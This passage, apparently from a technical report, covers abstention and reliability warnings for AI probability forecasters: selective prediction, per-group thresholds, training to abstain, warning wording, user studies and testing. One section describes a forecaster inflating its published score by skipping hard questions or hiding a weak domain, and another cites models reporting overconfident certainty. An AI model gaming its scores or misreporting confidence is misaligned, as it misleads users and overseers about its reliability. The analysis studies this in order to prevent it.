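The rule also treats every weakness above 0.02 as equally harmful. If harm grows with the excess error, the developer can compare the expected amount by which that error exceeds 0.02, counting smaller errors as zero. This amount is 0.0084 in space and 0.0063 in health. Both domains have the same chance of weakness, but the warning matters about a third more in space because a record of only ten questions leaves a greater chance of severe weakness.

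### Selective prediction

Researchers who study abstention usually work with questions that have a right answer. In selective prediction, a system gives each answer a confidence score and abstains when the score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system answer less often and usually lowers the error rate among the answers it does give.

For example, a system might be right 95% of the time on 40 easy questions, 80% of the time on 30 harder ones and 60% of the time on the 30 hardest. If it answers all 100, its error rate is 20%. If it declines the hardest 30, it answers 70% of the questions with an error rate of 11%. If it answers only the easy ones, it answers 40% of the questions with an error rate of 5%.

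Neither a model's answer rate nor its accuracy on the questions it answers is informative alone. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it gives right answers to only about 5%, compared with 72%. The second model might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so a fair comparison has to hold the answer rate fixed.

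Here too, the threshold can depend on how serious an error would be. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives a correct answer a score of 1 − τ, a wrong answer −τ and an abstention zero. With τ at 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 0.85. The rule relies on an accurate estimate of that chance, which the system may not have in a domain with few resolved questions.

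### How many questions a guarantee takes

Another approach is to set a limit on the error rate and look for a threshold that keeps the system within it. The error rate observed on past questions may be low by luck, so *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each candidate threshold. The procedure then chooses the threshold that allows the most answers while keeping the bound below the limit, or reports that the limit is unattainable if no threshold passes.

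The bound is simplest when the system has made no errors. Suppose the limit on the error rate is 10% and the required confidence is 95%. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be 0.9ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5% at n = 29, so certifying the limit takes 29 questions with no errors. With one error it takes 46 questions, and with two it takes 61.

A developer who wants the guarantee to hold for several groups at once needs more questions without an error in each group. If five groups share the 5% allowance for false assurance, each gets 1%, so 0.9ⁿ has to fall below 0.01, which takes 44 questions without an error per group. The allowance also has to be split when the developer tries many thresholds. Dong and Shinnou divide it by the number of thresholds, so a single group with 100 candidate thresholds needs 73 questions without an error.

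These are minimums, and a good system will often fail to meet them. A system with a true error rate of 5% has a 23% chance of answering 29 questions without an error.

### A threshold for each group

A single threshold can satisfy an overall limit while one group of questions has far too many errors. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a separate threshold for each node of a topic tree:

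1. Put all past questions at the top of the tree and divide them into smaller groups below. Remove any group with fewer than 30 questions.
2. Divide the 5% allowance equally among the remaining groups.
3. Start with the smallest groups. In each, find the most permissive confidence threshold at which the upper bound on the error rate is at most 10%. If none passes, leave the group uncertified.
4. Move up to the broader groups, but use only the questions that the smaller groups did not answer.
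5. For a new question, try the narrowest certified group first. If the answer's confidence is too low for that group's threshold, try the next broader group. If no group accepts the answer, abstain.

Step 4 is needed because the smaller groups answer the easier questions, which leaves the harder ones for the broader group. A threshold set on all questions would therefore be too permissive for the broader group.

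Salem and colleagues tested the method with three small language models on 1,172 school science questions. They randomly split the questions in half 500 times, each time setting the thresholds on one half and measuring errors on the other.

| Model | Method | Answer rate | Error rate among answers | Trials above the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | One threshold | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
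| Qwen3-4B | Threshold per group | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One threshold | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Threshold per group | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | One threshold | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Threshold per group | 8.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The drawback was a lower answer rate, which fell by 37 percentage points for Qwen and 22 for Llama, the two main models. Sharing the allowance accounted for about 11 points of Qwen's drop, and setting the broader thresholds on leftover questions accounted for most of the rest.

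The single threshold exceeded the limit more than the intended 5% of the time. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of questions used to set the threshold. Choosing among 100 thresholds without dividing the allowance among them, as Dong and Shinnou do, may also have contributed.

A single threshold did much worse when the mix of questions changed. When hard questions rose from a third to half of the total, Qwen exceeded the limit in 47% of trials and Llama in 32%. Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions kept both models within the limit every time. A forecaster could face a similar shift if users begin asking about an unfamiliar region.

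However, most of the added safety came from answering less often. When Salem and colleagues tuned a single threshold to match the group method's answer rate, it protected the worst group about equally well in five of six comparisons. The group method's advantage is that it finds a safe answer rate automatically, whereas the tuned threshold needed that rate as an input.

The test also provides little evidence about topics, because the science questions had no topic labels. The groups were instead difficulty levels based mainly on the model's own confidence. On a harder test with 57 subjects, Qwen and Gemma abstained on every question, because more than half of their answers were wrong and no useful threshold could pass. Llama answered some questions but exceeded the limit in its worst group.

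Wrongly recorded outcomes make the answer rate fall further. In a test with one threshold for all questions, flipping 5% of the correctness labels reduced Qwen's answer rate from 84.9% to 56.6%, and flipping 10% reduced it to 8.5%. Errors stayed within the limit, but a forecaster whose questions are resolved carelessly could decline to answer nearly every question.

### Why forecasts need a different measure of error

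These methods count each answer as right or wrong, but a probability forecast is neither right nor wrong. If an event's true chance is 0.6, the best possible forecast is 0.6, yet 40% of the time that forecast will be on the wrong side of 0.5. A system that had to keep such errors below 10% would answer mainly when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

Declining to answer when the market price is near 0.5 often removes the wrong questions. In the test by Lee and colleagues, models did best against the market on those questions.

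The limit should therefore apply to excess error. A group would pass if the upper bound on its average excess error was below a tolerance such as 0.02. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a way to calculate the bound without knowing the true chances. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by d, the difference between their average Brier scores over N independent questions has a standard deviation of at most d/√N. If d is 0.1 and N is 100, this is at most 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 is unlikely to be luck.

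This takes many more questions than the right-or-wrong version. Suppose forecasts typically differ from the reference by 0.2 and the observed excess error is zero. Showing with 95% confidence that the true excess error is below 0.02 takes about 270 questions, because 1.645 × 0.2/√270 is about 0.02. If five groups share the 5% error allowance equally, each group needs about 540 questions.

The six-domain example shows how the group method would work with this measure. Space has too few questions to form its own group, so five groups share the allowance: the other four domains with a record, and a broad group of everything left after the domains have been tried. To keep the example simple, the system answers either all or none of a group's questions without a warning.

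| Group | Questions | Observed excess error | Upper bound | Below 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 400 | −0.020 | +0.003 | Yes |
| Economics | 300 | 0.000 | +0.027 | No |
| Sports | 240 | +0.010 | +0.040 | No |
| Health | 50 | +0.030 | +0.096 | No |
| Everything except politics | 600 | +0.008 | +0.027 | No |

Only politics passes. If the developer had tested the broad group on all 1,000 questions, its upper bound would have been +0.011 and it would have passed. Every domain would have received plain answers through the broad group, including space, where the chance of weakness is 42%. Fallback is safe only if the good record in politics cannot make the other domains pass.

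The cost rule also gave plain answers in economics and sports. The methods' results differ mainly because the methods demand different amounts of proof. Requiring 95% confidence that a domain is sound is roughly like warning whenever the chance of weakness is above 5%, which makes sense if a missed weakness is 19 times as harmful as a needless warning. With 1% for each group, the implied ratio is 99 to 1. Such a strict standard may suit a system that acts on its own forecasts, but for most users it would put warnings on nearly every answer.

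### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the language model itself to decide when to answer. The evidence from 2026 favours making that decision outside the model, but nearly all of it comes from questions with known answers.

Zhang and colleagues compared training models to abstain with adding a separate filter that withholds low-confidence answers. They tested three open models on three sets of factual questions and held the answer rate equal. One training method, TruthRL, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and scores abstentions in between. When models trained this way abstained, the original model's answer would have been wrong 84.3% of the time. The figure for the best filter on the original model was 84.6%. The trained models still made fewer errors overall, because training had improved their answers.

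Training also made the answer rate hard to adjust. Zhang and colleagues retrained the models with different rewards for abstaining, but the answer rate varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. Such a forecaster could not answer more or less often depending on how much a wrong forecast would harm the user. Training for accuracy alone and then adding a filter gave an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average, and the developer could still change the filter's threshold.

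Terven and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with one model, Qwen3-14B. They trained a second component to judge whether each answer was correct. On one set of trivia questions, filtering answers by these judgments instead of the original model's confidence raised the answer rate from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Most of the increase in answers came at the stricter of two thresholds, where the original filter let through only two of 2,000 answers. Reinforcement learning on the model itself gave no clear gain.

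The improvement only partly carried over to a second set of questions, where the trained component did better than the original filter but slightly worse than a system that always abstained. This is a reason to distrust a forecaster's filter in domains where it has not been tested, which are often those where the forecaster's track record is thin.

Training a model to decide when to abstain can also make it worse at the task itself. Yang and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on labels marking only whether to solve a problem or pass it on kept 33.7% of their original problem-solving performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. Reinforcement learning preserved that performance. A developer who trains a forecaster to abstain should therefore check that its forecasts have not become worse.

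There is little evidence on abstention in forecasting itself. *FinAbstain* (2026) gives a detailed design for a financial forecaster that abstains when its sources conflict or its evidence is weak, but the paper's figures are simulated.

### When the user has to decide anyway

Declining to answer a trivia question usually does little harm. But someone who has to set a budget before an interest-rate decision will use some probability, even if it is only an unstated guess. Declining to answer helps that person only if their own guess is better than the forecast would have been.

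Suppose the system's forecasts in a domain have an expected Brier score of 0.195, compared with 0.180 for the reference forecast and 0.230 for the user's own guesses. The system is 0.015 worse than the reference, but withholding its forecast would leave the user with guesses that are 0.035 worse still. The best response is to show the reference, or a blend of the two forecasts if the record supports one, with a warning about the system's own forecast. If the system has no usable reference, giving its forecast with a warning is still better than declining to answer, provided that the user does not give the forecast too much weight.

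Declining to answer makes more sense when the user can wait for better information or consult a better source. It is also right when the question is too vague to resolve, or when a check finds a fault that the system cannot fix, such as a misread condition. In those cases the system should explain why it declined, since the user may be able to reword the question.

Frequent abstention also affects some users more than others. Salem and colleagues point out that limiting errors in every group does not equalise how often each group gets an answer. In forecasting, people who ask about countries with few past questions would get the fewest answers. A forecast with a warning would still give them a probability.

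Finally, abstaining can prevent a thin record from growing. If the system declines every question about space and stores nothing, it will have no more evidence next year than it has now. Even when it declines to give the user a probability, it should record a forecast privately and score it when the question resolves.

### Looking good by choosing easy questions

A system that is allowed to abstain can improve its published score without forecasting any better. Suppose 500 events each have a true chance of 0.05, another 500 each have a true chance of 0.5, and the system assigns each event its true chance. Its expected Brier score is 0.149 if it forecasts all 1,000 events and 0.048 if it forecasts only the first 500.

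Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show how strong this incentive is. A forecaster with an average score of p(1 − p) can expect a worse average after answering any question whose true chance lies between p and 1 − p, even if it knows that chance. If its average is 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, it should skip every question with a chance between 0.2 and 0.8. A forecast of 0.45 is certain to worsen that average, because it will score at least 0.45² = 0.2025 whatever happens.

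People seem to respond to such incentives. *An IRT forecasting model* argues that forecasters tend to choose questions that look easy or fall within their expertise, which typically makes them appear more skilled than they are. But Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) found in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* that good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, so the choice of questions is evidence about ability.

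Adjusting for difficulty removes much of the advantage of answering only easy questions. Murphy uses an adjusted Brier score that subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty and adds back the average difficulty. For market questions, the estimate is the market price's squared error, so the adjusted score is the forecaster's error in excess of the market's, plus a constant. A forecaster then gains nothing from an easy question if the market's error on it is also low.

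Even a forecaster judged by its average excess error has a reason to skip useful questions. Suppose the market gives an event a 5% chance and the forecaster knows it will not happen. A forecast of zero beats the market by 0.0025. If the forecaster's average excess error is −0.02, this correct forecast makes the average worse. A forecaster can also hide a weak domain by declining every question in it.

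The remedy is to count every question users asked and score each abstention as if the system had given the reference forecast, which has an excess error of zero. A forecaster that answers 500 of 1,000 questions with an average excess error of −0.02 then scores −0.01. One that answers all 1,000 with an average of −0.015 rightly scores better, because it improved on the reference by more in total.

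## How to word and display the warning

An answer with a warning contains both a forecast, such as a 30% chance that Kenya's central bank will cut its main interest rate by June 30, 2027, and a statement about how far to trust that forecast. Users can easily mistake the warning for part of the forecast.

### Why "30%, low confidence" misleads

Readers can misunderstand "30%, low confidence" in at least two ways. They may think that low confidence makes the chance lower than 30%, or that "low confidence" repeats the 30%, since an event with a 30% chance will probably not happen. The phrase is meant to tell them that there is little evidence about how accurate the system is on such questions. Events that it puts at 30% might happen 15% of the time or 45% of the time.

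Suppose a lender would lose 100 if the bank cut rates and can insure against the loss for 25. The insurance is worth buying when the chance of a cut is above 25%, so it is worth buying at a forecast of 30%. If the forecast's error could equally go either way, the best single estimate is still 30% after the warning, and the insurance is still worth buying. A lender who instead reads the warning as "probably less than 30%" may decide not to buy it.

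The warning matters if the lender can buy the same insurance next month, after more evidence arrives. Friedman and Zeckhauser make a similar point about intelligence reports in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*. Whether to act now or wait depends partly on how much new evidence is expected to change the estimate, even though standard decision theory treats a 30% chance the same whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak.

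### How climate and intelligence reports separate the two

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Likelihood describes the chance of an outcome, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Confidence describes the evidence and how far experts agree, from "very low" to "very high", and readers should not interpret it as a probability.

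Two of the panel's rules would also suit a forecaster. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, so a forecaster should not report 50% just because it lacks information. Authors also normally give a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high, and then they need not mention confidence. A forecaster that followed this rule would show no confidence label on ordinary answers.

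Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that authors applied the panel's system inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, forbids American intelligence analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The rule followed complaints from senior readers that the combination was confusing.

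The US National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written in 2019, reports that agencies still disagreed about what confidence levels meant, even when they stated confidence and probability in separate sentences. They used different criteria, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate". Analysts struggled to say what a confidence level added, because the factors that determine confidence, such as the quality of sources, also affect the probability.

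Friedman and Zeckhauser show that it can make sense to give a near-certain forecast with low confidence, although the paper calls it nonsensical to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then claim low confidence. A doctor who has run no tests can say that a patient very probably does not have a rare disease, because few people have it. Similarly, a forecaster with no record on a particular disease can reasonably give a new vaccine a 1% chance of appearing next month, because new vaccines are rare. The user then needs to know that the 1% comes from how often new vaccines have appeared in the past.

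British agencies explain their confidence ratings. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes a probability scale and a separate confidence rating of high, moderate or low. A statement with the rating gives the source of the remaining uncertainty, its effect and, where appropriate, what could increase confidence. For a forecaster, that statement is more useful than the rating. A user who reads "Only 12 similar questions have resolved" knows what is missing, while "low confidence" could refer to the evidence, the method or the event.

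*Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that decision-makers need to know how to interpret experts' stated confidence in light of experience, because some experts know how much they know and others do not. An automated forecaster can provide that experience directly by counting its past results, which many analysts cannot do.

Intelligence agencies and the IPCC often use words for probability, but the same word can mean different things:

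| Term | IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | about 55–75% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | about 25–35% |
| Very or highly unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | about 10–20% |

An automated forecaster already produces a number, so replacing it with a word would only remove information. British agencies avoid numbers, but that is because most of their judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a number could seem too precise. Verbal scales also have gaps and disagree with each other. A 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to the IPCC, and a 7% chance falls between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely" on the British scale.

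In the second of two experiments in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) found that numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than the implied recommendation, while words conveyed the recommendation more clearly than the probability. A good message therefore gives the chance as a number and the advice in a sentence.

### What experiments with users have found

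Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people can use the two kinds of statement separately. They gave 223 national security professionals three scenarios. In one, about a hostage rescue, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a particular building at either 60% or 75%. The next sentence described how reliable the evidence was, how much the analysts disagreed and whether further investigation could change their estimate.

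The probability and the three other statements each affected the professionals' judgements independently. Being told that the estimate could change affected their willingness to wait for more information about twice as much as it affected any other answer. This suggests that readers, or at least professionals, can understand a separate sentence about the basis of a forecast. But the experiment measured opinions about what to do, and the scenarios had no right answers, so it could not show whether the extra statements improved decisions.

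The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes the trust people report from measures of whether they rely on an AI too much or too little. A warning that lowers trust is useful only if it lowers reliance on the weak forecasts more than on the good ones.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a domain track record. In it, 272 people judged whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. Most of them received suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time, and one group also saw the AI's accuracy for similar individuals. Each person did ten practice tasks and 40 scored ones, and learned after each whether they had been right.

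| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI suggestion | 78.0% |
| Suggestion only | 79.0% |
| Suggestion and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Suggestion and accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |
| Suggestion and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |

Showing accuracy for similar individuals led to about one more correct decision in 40 than showing the suggestion alone. That difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI, whom the researchers recruited separately. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 80%, so even the best group gained little by deciding when to overrule it.

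The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 scored tasks. The display correctly signalled below-average reliability on four of those, but misleadingly signalled above-average reliability on the other four. Compared with people who saw only the AI's suggestion, those who also saw its accuracy for similar individuals followed the wrong suggestion less often when the display signalled low reliability and more often when it signalled high reliability. The misleading record therefore did harm, which is a reason to show a shrunken estimate instead of a raw score that looks good by chance.

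A second experiment found no benefit. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions and a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Three groups saw the model's uncertainty in different forms, and a fourth saw none.

| Uncertainty display | Correct answers | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
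| None | 65.7% | 67.4% | 4.25 |
| One score for the whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 3.96 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 64.8% | 73.0% | 4.16 |

No display significantly changed accuracy. However, with 48 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of about five percentage points. A single score and scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers, but no display significantly changed their confidence in the AI's answers. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step reduced independent checking, with web searches falling from 34.2% of questions to 24.7%.

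The two studies' results may differ because of what participants could learn. Behzad and colleagues gave feedback after every decision, so participants could discover how reliable the figures were. Those figures came from the AI's past results, whereas Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's own uncertainty, which often stays low when the answer is wrong. Forecasts combine features of both experiments, since a track record comes from real outcomes but users may wait months for feedback. Neither study tested probabilities of future events or told people that a record was thin, so the benefit of such a warning remains unproven.

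Changing people's confidence is easier than improving their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were 0.2 to 0.4 points more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that adding explanations to an AI's predictions raised confidence without improving accuracy.

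Persuasive explanations can also make people less selective about which predictions they rely on. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the AI's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding persuasive arguments increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and accuracy did not improve. A persuasive explanation of a forecast could therefore cancel out the warning next to it.

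The wording may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on a model's wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. That finding concerns vague expressions of doubt and may not apply to a sentence that gives the number of past questions.

The developer should write fixed warning messages and have ordinary software insert the numbers from the track record. This is safer than having a language model write the warning from scratch. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises studies in which models rarely hedged, or reported confidence averaging 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. In one study, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when a warning may matter most.

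### The forecast for 2040

A commercial forecast can leave out the forecaster's track record. For example, in July 2026 FutureSearch's system gave Astral Codex Ten a 7% probability that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The $8 answer included four reasons, two suggestions for further questions and a list of 212 sources.

The system's reasons were useful. They included the number of viruses, people's reluctance to use a nasal spray, the project's tight timetable, and the difficulty of measuring success, because the United States does not routinely count colds across the population. But the answer that Astral Codex Ten quotes does not include any information about how accurate the system has been on long-range questions.

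The sources show that the system did a lot of research, but not that its forecasts 14 years ahead are accurate. They may still make the answer more convincing. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that users tend to trust answers with references even when the references are irrelevant or invented, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also notes that citations can raise trust when their support is weak.

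Agreement with other forecasters is only slightly more reassuring. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one reads an ambiguity in the question. All three could be making the same mistake, such as underestimating how much AI will speed up medical research. According to FutureSearch's answer, halving infections would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration", so its forecast depends partly on AI progress, about which forecasters have often been too cautious.

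A better answer would put a message like this above the reasons:

> There is a **7% chance** that US respiratory infections will halve by 2040, and a 93% chance that they will not. We have not been able to test forecasts this far ahead, because none of our forecasts for more than ten years ahead has resolved. We also have no market price or past frequency to compare this one with. It could be too low or too high, and faster medical research thanks to AI would raise it. If your decision would change if the chance were 2% or 20%, it would help to ask about earlier steps, such as whether a nasal spray will pass a large trial by 2028. You would also need to decide how to measure the fall in infections before relying on this forecast.

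The message gives both the chance that the event happens and the chance that it does not, which Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend because framing affects how people interpret a risk. It avoids the phrase "low confidence" and says that the forecast could be too high or too low. The 2% and 20% are values for testing the decision, not a confidence interval, because there is no record from which to calculate one. The difference between them matters to a donor who needs at least a 5% chance to support the project, but not to one who would support it at any chance above 1%.

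The advice about earlier steps also improves on one of FutureSearch's suggestions, to ask about a 25% reduction by 2035. That target is easier to meet, but the outcome would still be nine years away. A trial result by 2028 could change the user's plans much sooner. Telling the Future argues that a probability is hard to use on its own, because decision-makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less likely.

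### Messages for four cases

The four example messages below are for an imaginary forecaster, one for each condition that triggers a warning. Each gives the number of resolved questions, a comparison and a suggested action.

When a question is hard for everyone, the user should not waste time looking for a better forecast:

> There is a **51% chance** that this share will close higher on Friday than it did today.
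>
> Share prices are very hard to predict over a few days. On 240 resolved questions like this one, our forecasts were about as accurate as answering 50% every time, and no other method we tested did better. More research is unlikely to help, so it makes sense to plan for both outcomes.

When the reference forecast is better, it should take the main position:

> **4% chance**, based on the market price.
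>
> We are showing the market price because it has been more accurate than our forecasts on questions like this. On 300 resolved questions with prices below 10%, its average error score was 0.040 and ours was 0.052 (lower is better). We suggest using the market price unless you have information that traders lack.

This message suits a domain where the system's own forecast deserves almost no weight. With these scores, that is true if the forecasts typically differ from the market price by about 0.11. The system can put its own forecast of, say, 15% behind a link so that users do not average it with the market's 4%.

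When the system has corrected a known error, users need to know that they should not correct it again:

> We estimate an **82% chance** that the company meets its sales target. We have already corrected this estimate because our original forecasts on 400 resolved questions like this one were too extreme. After correction, those forecasts were about as accurate as the market price, so you can use 82% as it stands.

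The original forecast in this example was 90%. Showing it beside the corrected forecast would make the correction easier to check, but it could lead some users to settle on a figure in between. The original number therefore belongs on a details page.

When the record is thin, the message should avoid implying that the forecast is bad:

> We estimate a **30% chance** that Kenya's central bank will cut its main interest rate by June 30, 2027. Only 12 of our forecasts on questions like this have resolved, too few to show whether they are better or worse than relying on past frequency. The bank cut rates in 40% of similar past periods. If your decision would differ between 30% and 40%, you may want to consult a specialist or wait for the bank's next meeting.

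A thin record with poor early results might need both the fourth message and the reference forecast. The system should then lead with whichever affects the user's decision more and put the other in the details.

### Where to put the warning and how often to show it

The warning should appear directly below the probability and above the reasons. Users who read several persuasive paragraphs first may decide to trust the forecast before they see the warning, and users who copy only the top of the answer would miss a warning placed at the end. None of these experiments compared positions for a warning about a forecast, so this advice is inferred from the findings about persuasive explanations.

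The main message needs only two to four short sentences, which should give the problem, the evidence for it and the suggested action. The Brier scores, the definition of the domain and the uncertainty of the reliability estimate can go behind a link. Extra detail next to the answer does not always help. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, the detailed displays did not improve accuracy, and one of them reduced checking.

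A general notice that AI can make mistakes is no substitute for a warning about a weak track record, because it appears on every answer and users can't use it to identify which answers need more care. Villavicencio and colleagues observe that such notices are common, yet people still often accept wrong answers without checking.

Specific warnings can become just as easy to ignore if they appear too often. In the earlier example with six domains, a missed weakness was four times as bad as a needless warning. If users ask about all six domains equally often, half of the answers carry a warning, and about 64% of those warnings are needless. If a missed weakness is only twice as bad, a third of the answers carry a warning, but 58% of those warnings are still needless.

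Users may also think a justified warning was false. Suppose the forecaster says 70%, the reference says 50%, and the true chance is 50%. The forecaster's expected excess error is +0.04, which is a clear weakness. But the event happens half the time, and then the forecaster scores better than the reference. A user who judges each warning by one outcome would conclude half the warnings were wrong.

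A user who reads "this forecast is probably wrong" may judge the warning by a single result. If the forecast turns out to be right, the user could trust later warnings less, because people also learn from what they see. *First Impressions* (2026) describes an earlier study in which both an AI's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust. A warning such as "Our forecasts on 50 similar questions were less accurate than past frequency" remains true whatever the next result is.

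The developer can also reduce the number of warnings without hiding weaknesses. It can use ordinary notes for questions that are hard for everyone and for errors the system has already corrected, and reserve the warning style for forecasts that may be worse than the reference. If a user asks ten questions in the same weak domain, the full message can appear with the first answer and a one-line version with the other nine. The short version should still give the number of resolved questions, because the user may share a later answer with someone who never saw the first.

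Users may assume that a forecast without a warning is reliable, and a green "high reliability" label would encourage this. In the study by Behzad and colleagues, favourable figures made people more likely to follow the AI's mistakes. A neutral link such as "See our record on 300 similar questions" lets users check the evidence without suggesting that this forecast is reliable.

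## Testing the warnings and keeping them up to date

A warning predicts that the system's excess error will be higher on questions with the warning than on questions without it. To test this, the developer fixes the warning rule, including the domains, estimation method and threshold, on a set date and applies it unchanged to every later question. The test uses only later questions because testing the rule on the questions used to create it would be circular. When the later questions resolve, the developer compares the average excess error of those that had a warning with that of those that didn't.

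The comparison has to use excess error, because by Brier score alone a rule that warned about every share price would look excellent.

### How many outcomes the test takes

Suppose 1,000 later questions resolve, 200 with a warning and 800 without, and excess error has a standard deviation of 0.2 per question. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of

0.2 × √(1/200 + 1/800) = 0.016.

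If the true difference is 0.03, the expected result is 1.9 standard errors above zero, and a test at the usual 5% level will detect it slightly less than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 2,200 outcomes, split in the same proportions.

Even this is optimistic if the developer wants to know how well the rule will identify weak domains in future. Suppose the 1,000 questions come from 20 equal domains, four of which have warnings, and true excess error varies by 0.03 between domains within each group. The standard error then rises to 0.023, so the same difference is only 1.3 standard errors.

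Without a reference forecast, the test would usually need far more questions. If the forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.7 and the reference, a market, gives it 0.6, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, a gap of 0.40. The excess error, which is the forecaster's score minus the market's, is −0.07 or +0.13, a gap of 0.20. Halving the gap cuts the number of questions needed to a quarter.

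Pairing also removes much of the effect of question difficulty. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), which compared seven models, differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores and differences between models for 0.5%. Yuan and colleagues point out that two models' separate confidence intervals can look almost the same even when one model does better on every question.

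Luck still affects a comparison between two forecasters when they answer the same questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* considers a forecaster who is wrong by ten percentage points on every question. This forecaster has a 16% chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

### Does a 40% chance of weakness mean 40%?

The developer can also check whether the system's estimates of weakness are calibrated. Of the domains it gives a 40% chance of being weak, about 40% should turn out weak. But nobody observes a domain's true excess error, only a later score that includes chance error. The developer should therefore calculate how often that later score should exceed the threshold. The figures below are for the earlier forecaster with six domains, a threshold of 0.02 and 50 later questions in each domain.

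| Domain | Chance of true weakness | Chance of a later score above 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | about 0 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Sports | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Health | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Space | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| New domain | 0.25 | 0.31 |

A developer who compared later scores with the middle column would see economics fail a quarter of the time and wrongly conclude that the system had been too confident about it.

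This check needs many domains. If 50 domains each have a 40% chance of a high later score, the expected number is 20, but anything from about 13 to 27 would be unsurprising. With ten domains, the expected number is four, but anything from one to seven would be unsurprising. Repeating the check every quarter helps less than it seems to, because a domain that is weak in one quarter will probably be weak in the next.

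Medical researchers have run a similar check on grades of evidence. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, examined whether 160 findings stayed stable as new studies appeared. Experts had expected at least 86% of findings with the highest grade to stay stable, but only 71–76% did, depending on the definition of stable. They had expected at most 33% of findings with the lowest grade to stay stable, but 54% did by the strictest definition. The chance that a stable finding had a better grade than an unstable one was only 56–58%, compared with 50% if grades were assigned at random.

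The top grade had only 17 findings and the bottom grade 24, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A later study by Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence*, was more favourable to the grades. The medical results are a reason to test whether warnings about thin track records exaggerate the danger.

### Comparison with simpler rules

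A complicated estimate is worth using only if it gives better warnings than a simple rule, such as warning whenever a domain has fewer than 30 resolved questions or whenever the observed excess error is above 0.02. If a missed weakness is four times as bad as a needless warning, the expected losses in the six-domain example are as follows.

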